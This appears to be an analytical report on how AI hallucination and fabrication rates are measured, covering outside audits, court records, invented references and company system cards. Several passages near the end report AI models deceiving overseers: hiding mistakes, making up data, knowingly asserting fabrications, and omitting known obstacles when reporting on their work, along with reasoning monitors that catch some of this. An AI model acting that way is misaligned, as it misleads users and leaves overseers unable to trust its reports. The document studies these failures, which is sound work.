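The harm from citations that is hardest to see is false assurance, because a citation looks like proof that somebody has checked the claim. Suppose 5% of the claims in an uncited answer are wrong, and readers check half of all claims and catch every error in those they check. They miss errors in 2.5% of claims. If citations reduce the error rate to 3% but readers now check only one claim in ten, they miss errors in 2.7%, so they believe slightly more false claims even though the product fabricates less.

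## Audits of products in use and counts of published errors

A chatbot product combines a language model with standing instructions, called a system prompt, and usually a search tool, and the company behind it can replace the model at any time. Benchmarks that send questions straight to a model miss the effects of these additions and changes. In an audit, outsiders question the product itself, so the results include errors that a bad search or a badly worded system prompt would cause for customers. Auditors can also use questions that real people have asked.

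Audits also have weaknesses. People usually mark the answers by hand, so samples are small, and many auditors choose questions they expect the product to get wrong. By the time the results appear, the company has often changed the product.

### Legal research tools

The audit in *Hallucination-Free?* covered three products that search a legal database before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. Researchers at Stanford and Yale assembled 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general legal research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before running them, so they couldn't keep only the ones that made the tools fail.

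They pasted each question into the product's chat window and marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. A fourth marker re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first labels and agreed with those labels 85% of the time (a kappa of 0.77). The last column below excludes incomplete answers (refusals and answers without citations) from the denominator.

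| Tool (2024 versions) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

With about 200 questions per tool, the hallucination rates have margins of error of five to seven percentage points. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers rather than case law, matched Lexis+ AI's rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for errors. If errors were independent and equally common per word, Lexis's rate would have been roughly 26% with answers as long as Westlaw's, so length could explain about half the gap between the two.

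Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases. Westlaw reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which can't happen on a question of federal law. In an exchange outside the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it offered a real case decided by another judge. Westlaw also invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The 17% and 33% rates include both misreadings and inventions, so the rate of outright invention must be lower.

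The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Critics objected that lawyers would use the company's Westlaw tool to research case law. The researchers reply that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out. They added that tool in June 2024. It gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

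The other objection concerned the meaning of "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", which is easier to defend if only invented cases count as hallucinations. After the tests, LexisNexis released a new version and promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not that its answers would be perfect. A company can reasonably advertise that narrower claim if it explains it, but the study's wider definition is the relevant one for a lawyer deciding whether to rely on an answer.

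All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the comparison was slightly unfair to GPT-4. It had no documents to consult, and the researchers instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it less likely to express doubt.

The figures have also remained in use longer than the products they describe. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17% to 33% as the rate at which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate, citing the study's 2025 journal version. The study provides no evidence that those rates apply to the tools on sale in 2026.

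### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from audience members to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether the assistant had presented opinion as fact or added its own slant.

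They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, which include giving no source at all, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers overall, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%.

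Even the 20% includes errors that are not fabrications, such as outdated facts, which were among the most common. Several assistants named Francis as pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The error rate for quotations is closer to a fabrication rate. Among the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation, or about 5% of all answers. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed words to the city council that the evaluator could not find anywhere. But the 12% also includes real quotations with altered wording or the wrong speaker.

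The results depended heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users do and which gave the assistants another way to fail. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they compete with these products for audiences and the same report recommends more control over how AI companies use their work.

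The BBC had run a smaller round in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists assessed answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Between the two rounds, the share of answers assessed by the BBC that had a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

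No later round seems to have followed. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when the EBU called in July 2026 for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news answers, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

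More recent audits by others have mostly used harder questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also reported a 90% failure rate on elections, which combines accuracy with bias and the choice of sources.

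NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false stories that are already circulating. The trend in its results depends on whether refusals count as failures. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the failure rate, which counts both repeating the false claim and declining to answer, fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Refusals made up 31 points of the earlier figure and none of the later one, so the share of replies that repeated a falsehood rose from about 18% to 35%. Among replies that were not refusals, the share rose from 26% to 35%.

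Results had improved somewhat by 2026. In January, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the falsehoods, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's reporter Huo found that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These tests measure whether a product repeats other people's false claims, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still make up quotations.

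### Full Fact's tests

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026 that shows how hard it can be to tell which product an audit has tested. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, and they asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, including an answer that treated an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

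Full Fact didn't publish the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. The count is also hard to interpret. Full Fact groups models that failed on the same claim, and counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers. Five of the 39 entries record models repeating an earlier mistake after the fact check had appeared. Most of the errors are misidentified pictures and videos rather than fabrications in the narrow sense, but some are clear inventions. For example, Grok falsely claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass".

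OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through an API, which lets other software send requests directly, instead of through the consumer apps that ordinary people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images, and Google said that two of the Gemini models were out of date. These objections are fair. A model that can't open a link may be guessing what the image shows, although it should then state that it couldn't access the image.

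Google also reported that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them. But Google ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks of the claims were already online, and Full Fact had found that several models corrected their answers once they could find its articles. Google's check therefore doesn't show how the website would have answered on the day a fake picture began to spread.

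For its next project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Their recurring faults were presenting old information as current and treating rules for one part of the UK as applying everywhere.

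Repeating a test daily can show whether a chatbot's reliability varies from day to day, which a single test can't. Ten weeks of testing produce about 1,500 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects.

### Hospital records and patients' questions

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' notes inside Epic's medical records software. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), Yesil Science's account of the preprint, reports that an automated detector split 706 summaries from seven hospitals into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. That is an average of about seven flagged units per summary.

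The weak point is the detector, which the researchers developed on 30 summaries and then compared with physicians' judgments on only five others. It agreed with the physicians on 97% of the 295 units in those five summaries and disagreed on nine. Assuming the detector performed the same way elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to establish even that range, because errors within a summary tend to occur together. Yesil Science, a health software company, describes every flagged unit as fabricated, but the detector's results don't support that claim.

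Two other findings depend less on the detector. The summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. When the tool summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs. The summaries may differ because they select different facts, so this doesn't by itself indicate fabrication, but a doctor can't rely on the tool to report the same things each time.

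Other medical studies found far lower rates with different methods. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and judged 1.47% to be hallucinated. The gap is more likely due to the change from human markers to an automated detector and from experimental set-ups to a working product. The difference in units doesn't explain it, because a rate per sentence should normally be higher than a rate per fact.

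In a hospital pilot at Stanford, physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries. They reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in only 2%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. These are shares of whole summaries, so the contrast with the 11.79% of units is larger than it looks. But busy physicians correcting a draft may not check every line. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on 100 admissions in which junior doctors edited AI drafts less than human ones, although senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Unlike most audits, that study compared AI drafts with what people write unaided.

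Patients also use general chatbots. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* compared 432 answers about heart failure with the American clinical guideline. Two reviewers (inter-rater kappa 0.84) found hallucinations in 40 answers, or 9.3%. The rates were 5.6% for DeepSeek, 7.4% for ChatGPT, 9.3% for Copilot and 14.8% for Perplexity. Each chatbot gave only 108 answers, so the confidence intervals are wide, and DeepSeek's true rate could be as high as 11.6% and Perplexity's as low as 9.3%. The difference among the four was still statistically significant in a test that accounted for the shared questions. Perplexity had the highest rate even though it is built around search, which fits the evidence that retrieval doesn't eliminate fabrication.

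### Court decisions

Fabrications also turn up after someone has relied on them. The best record of these is Damien Charlotin's database, which the French lawyer and data scientist describes on the page *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on content invented by AI. It excludes mere accusations, with a few exceptions at Charlotin's discretion, and doesn't cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

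The best-known court case involving citations fabricated by a language model is *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023). Lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record.

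The database held 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison (2025) drew attention to it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin had counted 1,352 by April 2026 and 1,455 by 17 May. Vaquill, a company that follows the database, put the total at 2,184 on 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of them in the United States. The database grew by about five entries a day after May, compared with fewer than four a day over the previous year. Some additions are older decisions that Charlotin learned of later.

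Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) analysed the cases up to December 2025. Fabricated citations were the most common type, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Most decisions didn't identify the AI tool. The tools that were named included ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis, and the writing assistant Grammarly. Grammarly's inclusion suggests that someone who uses software only to tidy up a brief may also be at risk.

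### Invented references in papers and reports

False references also appear in scientific papers, where researchers can count the total number of papers and calculate the share affected. *GhostCite*, the 2026 study of how models assemble false references, also checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at leading conferences on AI and computer security. It found invalid or fabricated references in 1.07% of the papers, with an 80.9% increase in 2025 alone.

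The same study asked 13 models to produce references in 40 fields, and between 14% and 95% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the model. These rates can't be compared directly with the 1.07%, which is a share of papers rather than references. But a paper usually has dozens of references, so if authors had commonly pasted in unchecked lists from such models, far more than 1% of papers would have contained a false reference. Most authors evidently either find their references in other ways or check them.

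The 1.07% rate covers all papers in the sample, whether or not their authors used AI. Nobody can calculate the rate for papers written with AI because authors seldom reveal how they compiled their references. If a fifth of the authors had used AI to compile references and were responsible for every invalid one, the rate among them would be about 5%. If a twentieth had, it would be about 21%. Some of the invalid references may also be human mistakes, since the sample includes papers from before chatbots were in common use.

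Consultancies have published fabrications as well. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after a university researcher noticed references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The discovery depended on one reader who knew the field well. Consultancies issue many reports that no such reader sees, and clients keep many others private, so the few exposed cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

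### Why the counts give no rate

A fabrication reaches Charlotin's database only after a series of other events, each with its own probability:

recorded cases = N × u × f × d

Here N is the number of court filings, u is the share prepared with AI, f is the share of those that still contain a fabrication when filed, and d is the share of these that a court notices and describes in a decision Charlotin finds. Only their product is known. An invented example shows how far the count and the rate can diverge.

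| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Prepared with AI (u) | 10% | 20% |
| Of those, filed with a fabrication (f) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Of those, noticed and recorded (d) | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 500 |

The number of recorded cases could rise by 150% while the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication falls by half. The real trend could be like this, or the share could be rising too, and the database can't show which.

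Detection has probably improved. Lawyers now know to look up their opponents' citations, and exposing a fabricated one may help them win. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule that requires filings to confirm that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and its reports accompany some of the entries in his own database. Publicity also brings in more cases, because he invites readers to send him any he has missed.

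Detection also affects which kinds of errors are counted, because an invented case is easier to spot than a misread one. This is probably one reason invented citations are the most common errors identified in court, while many of the errors the Stanford researchers found in legal research tools were misreadings of real cases.

The rate f includes only fabrications that remain after a lawyer has had the chance to remove them, so it depends on the lawyer's care as well as the model's accuracy. Even if N, u and d were known, f would therefore not be the model's fabrication rate. A better model could even raise f if lawyers came to trust it and stopped checking its output.

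The counts do establish a minimum of roughly 2,000 cases in which courts had dealt with fabricated material by October 2026. The true number of affected filings is certainly higher because, as Willison points out, the database contains only people who were caught. The individual records also show how fabrications reach the courts, which no benchmark can show. In *Mata*, the lawyers tried to prove the cases were real by asking the model that had invented them to supply their texts. Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around that case would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

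## What AI companies report about their own models

Auditors and courts see only a small part of what chatbots write. The companies that run the chatbots hold users' conversations and can test a model before releasing it. They publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a developer's own tests of a new model.

OpenAI's system cards show how much these results depend on the choice of prompts. In August 2025 the company gave rates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. By April 2026 it was reporting on conversations it had selected because users had found errors in them.

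### Rates on ordinary conversations

To evaluate GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A grading model with web access then checked each answer for factual errors. The first three columns below come from an OpenAI chart. The last column follows from them if the rate per claim pools the claims from all answers.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Errors per answer |
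|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

On average, gpt-5-thinking made about one error per three answers, but only one answer in 21 contained a major error. Most of the errors were almost certainly minor, because if all of them had been major, each answer with a major error would have contained about seven, nearly as many as the average number of claims per answer. The share of answers with a major error depends heavily on where the grader drew the line between minor and major.

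GPT-5 sent most questions to a faster model, gpt-5-main, and only the harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, so the typical user's experience was probably closer to the figures for gpt-5-main. That model's error rate per claim was more than twice that of gpt-5-thinking. It was only 26% lower than the rate for its predecessor, GPT-4o, while the rate for gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than that for o3.

Human judges agreed with this grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. If the grader had marked only 4.5% of these claims wrong, as it did for gpt-5-thinking, the people would have had to mark at least 20.5% wrong to disagree on 25%. That is unlikely if the grader caught more errors than they did, so the checked claims probably contained many more errors than gpt-5-thinking's answers. If so, the 75%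 doesn't show how the grader performs when errors are rare.

In December 2025, OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 on representative prompts, but it also measured deception in real traffic. Some users received replies from the model before its release, and software that monitors a model's written reasoning classed GPT-5.2 as deceptive 1.6% of the time. This rate was much lower than GPT-5.1's and slightly lower than GPT-5's.

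The monitors found fabricated facts or citations in at most 1.6% of cases. That figure also covers false accounts of tool use and answers that sound more confident than the model's reasoning. The true rate of fabrication could be higher, because a model's reasoning may show no sign that it invented a date, for example.

### Conversations chosen for their errors

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card included a factuality test in its baseline safety evaluations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no such test in that section. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a different kind of factuality test, which used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, with personal details removed.

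The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also use flagged conversations. Two OpenAI documents from October do the same: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI says it tests on hard prompts to concentrate on errors that harm users. Hard prompts also produce more errors, so developers can check far fewer claims to find out whether a change in training has helped. Suppose a new model makes 23% fewer errors per claim than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a test needs about 26,000 independent claims from each model if the old error rate is 1%, but only about 1,100 if it is 20%.

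The disadvantage of measuring errors on flagged conversations is that the absolute rates no longer describe ordinary use. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's error rates on these conversations should be much higher than its true rates in production, and warns against reading them as production rates.

The selection can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each answer 5% of prompts wrongly every time, but not the same prompts. If the test uses prompts on which users flagged the old model's errors, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about 5%. The new model will look 20 times better, even though the two are equally reliable. The real bias must be much smaller, because the flags come from users of several models and some errors disappear when a model answers again. It still favours a new model over any model whose users supplied the flags.

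Flagged conversations also contain only errors that somebody noticed. Users may flag a date they know is wrong, but they won't flag an invented reference they never look up. The test may therefore miss many of the fabrications most likely to mislead people.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a second measure, the share of cases in which the model repeats the specific error a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors much less often, possibly because it replaced some old errors with new ones, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three wrong birthdays. If a user had flagged the first date, neither of the other two would have counted as a repeated error. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings.

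### Why claims improved more than answers

OpenAI reported that, on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The company attributed the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

The 23% is ambiguous. If it means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% increase from any higher share would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, which is the reading used in the next example.

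Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer and 10% were wrong, while GPT-5.5 made 12.5 claims and 7.7% were wrong. If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

GPT-5.4: 1 − 0.9^10 = 65.1%

GPT-5.5: 1 − 0.923^12.5 = 63.3%

That is a relative fall of about 3%, so OpenAI's explanation works if answers contained roughly a quarter more claims. The average answer would then have 0.96 errors instead of 1, and 11.5 correct claims instead of 9. This would help readers who want more information but barely help those who need an answer free of errors.

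Another possible cause, besides longer answers, is that nearly every answer may already contain an error, in which case the rate per answer can't fall much until the rate per claim is very low. With 20 claims per answer, a fall from 20% to 15.4% wrong claims lowers the share of answers with an error from 98.8% to 96.5%, a relative fall of only 2.4%, even if length stays the same. Flagged conversations are prone to errors, so this effect could account for part of the gap. To tell the two causes apart, a reader would need the absolute rates and the number of claims per answer, which OpenAI had published for GPT-5.

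### Relative improvements and changing baselines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the models in ChatGPT, reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts. One represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, another consists of flagged conversations, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access grades the answers. The per-answer rate now counts answers with any factual error, whereas the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 rates counted only those with major errors, so the newer rate would be higher even for identical answers.

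GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by more than 60% on the set of medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI again warns that the rates don't show how common errors are in production.

The result for Sol looks very different from the slight improvement in the earlier GPT-5.6 card. The August version was a different model, but the baseline had also changed from GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, to GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly. A percentage reduction can look impressive just because the company compared its new model with a weaker one.

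Readers can't safely combine the reductions that companies report. *Public evidence library*, a website that collects companies' claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. It also lists a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on flagged conversations.

Combining the 52.5% reduction with Sol's 60% reduction would leave 19% of GPT-5.3 Instant's errors on the medical, legal and financial prompts. This calculation assumes the same prompts, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI had updated that model in May and June. It also doesn't give the final error rate, which could have fallen from 20% to 3.8% or from 1% to 0.19%.

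### Fabricated facts in simulated traffic

OpenAI continued to make some use of representative prompts. Beginning with a pilot for GPT-5.4, it used them to estimate how often a new model would behave deceptively after release. It takes real conversations with the previous model, removes personal details, and has the new model write its own version of the last reply. Another model labels the new replies, and OpenAI uses the labels to estimate how common each type of behaviour will be.

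One of the categories is fabricated facts, so this measure is closer to a fabrication rate than tests that count every factual error. The simulation suggested more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that some of the increase wasn't real, because removing personal details may create false positives in this category. It doesn't explain how, but a plausible case is a reply that correctly repeats a name the user gave. If the software has deleted the name from the user's message, the name will look invented.

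A company can check such a simulation by running the old model through it and comparing the result with that model's real traffic. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI found differences large enough to indicate meaningful bias. For GPT-5.5, it found a median error across categories of a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 30 per 100,000 replies into an estimate of 20 or 45. Chance could explain some of the differences between the estimated and real rates.

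Comparing two simulated models cancels any error that affects both equally, so the predicted changes are more reliable than the absolute rates. This doesn't solve the problem with fabricated facts, because OpenAI thought removing personal details might have affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of fabricated facts as "very low" but adds that the model judging this category is less precise than the others, meaning that a larger share of its flags are wrong. Precision does not measure how many fabrications the judge misses. The judgments also rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, so they are better suited to finding fabrications that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised as such. Its overall rate of factual errors could therefore be much higher.

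OpenAI had since changed the simulation too much to fairly compare GPT-5.5's real rates with the predictions in the GPT-5.5 card. That comparison would have been the best test of the method because it would have checked a published forecast against what happened.

### Anthropic's use of a shared test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, measures factual hallucinations with the public questions from AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test designed by Artificial Analysis. It uses the same net score, in which an abstention counts as zero.

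Opus 5 had an average net score of 0.49, or 49 on the scale that Artificial Analysis uses, which placed it between Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's two Mythos models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If they are, and if both are shares of all questions, then for every 100 questions Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones than Opus 4.8, and declined 17 fewer.

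The Decoder's report on the same upgrade, described earlier, put the increase in the hallucination rate at 14 points. The report used Artificial Analysis' rate per miss, which has a smaller denominator and so shows a larger increase. The two sources may also have used different questions. Someone who saw only the two increases might wrongly conclude that one source had made a mistake.

Sampling error alone gives a net score of 0.49 on the 600 public questions a 95% margin of error of 4 to 7 points on the 100-point scale, depending on how many questions the model declined. Anthropic's text gives no margin for this result. The questions had also been public since November 2025, and Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so the data could include some of them. Artificial Analysis' results on private questions help check for this.

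A shared test has an advantage over OpenAI's flagged conversations, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and compare models from different companies. But its score, like any closed-book score, doesn't measure how often users receive a fabrication.

Google DeepMind's FACTS tests also allow comparisons between companies' models. But Google chose the questions, and its own Gemini 3 Pro came first in the search test, so tests designed elsewhere are a useful check on that ranking.

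Anthropic also looked for signs of fabrication in Opus 5's internal activity. It used software to translate this activity into short descriptions, and had a version of Claude look for cases where these didn't match the model's visible reasoning. In one recurring pattern, the model internally represented invented facts as fabrications while writing them. Anthropic concludes more generally that Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

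If that finding is right, the model recognises some of its fabrications, and better training could teach it to admit them. But the transcripts came largely from an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had flagged them, so they can't show what share of fabrications the model recognises.

### The cards side by side

The next table compares the sections on hallucinations. "Not stated" means that the section's text doesn't give the information.

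| Card | Prompts | Denominator | Web tools | Grader | Uncertainty | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Claims, answers | On | Model with web access | 75% agreement with people, no margin | Relative in the text, absolute in a chart |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Claims, answers | On and off | Model with web access | Not stated | Absolute, mostly in charts |
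| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Claims, answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Relative in the text |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Public AA-Omniscience questions | All questions | Off | Not stated | Not stated | Absolute net score, changes from Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged, and high-stakes | Claims, answers | Not stated | Model with web access | Sol's gains statistically significant | Relative in the text |
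| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Comparison in words, values in a chart |

The GPT-5 card comes closest to showing users how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong, but it lacks a margin of error and a good measure of the grader's accuracy. The later OpenAI cards are more useful for comparing models on difficult conversations. None of the six sections gives a rate for fabrications separate from other factual errors.

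### Company figures and outside checks

The best argument for company figures is that companies have access to data and models that outsiders lack. Only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, so an outsider who writes test questions has to guess what people ask. A company can also test a model before release, and it knows the model's exact settings.

Companies publish some unflattering results about their own models. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5 hallucinated more than its predecessor, and OpenAI reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5. In *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, Constantin (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, and set rules for reporting future incidents. Six cases don't show how often this happens, but admissions like these are more credible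 than good news because the company has little to gain from inventing them.

OpenAI's newest system card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes developers' complaints of unstable behaviour and more hallucinations. Such complaints can alert a company to a problem, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs because people who have had trouble are more likely to post.

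The case against relying on companies' own figures is that companies choose the prompts, grader, settings and comparison, and have a product to sell. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement to track changes to the page. The first copies listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made Astra's rate 66% lower. About three hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which made it 79% lower. By the next evening the page showed the original figures again.

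OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made corrections so the numbers would be its best estimate. If the two runs were independent, chance could explain a fall from 4.2% to 2% in a test with fewer than about 480 answers. But Sol's rate fell by a similar number of points at the same time, which suggests a change in the grader or settings rather than chance.

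Readers couldn't settle the question because OpenAI had published too little about the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. A difference of a few points may not matter when a score is near 50%, but it can double or halve a hallucination rate of 4%.

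The Astra card has a dated change log, in which OpenAI explains that it revised the model's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the earlier run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are normal but that companies should report what changed in the test. OpenAI met that standard for the health test but not for the changes to the hallucination rate in the announcement.

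Test settings can make a company's model look better even when every reported number is accurate. The Astra announcement reported the best score from any level of reasoning effort, so the figures may differ from what most ChatGPT users get. A low hallucination rate at maximum effort is weak evidence of a low rate at the fast setting. In the August update, by contrast, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those.

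An outside test of Astra shows how much the set-up can affect a score. The Arc Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, found that Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of supporting tools and 63% with the standard set. OpenAI announced a score of 99.99%. The foundation's results confirm the high score but show that it depended on tools the standard test doesn't include. Outsiders can't make a similar comparison for a hallucination test whose prompts and grader are private.

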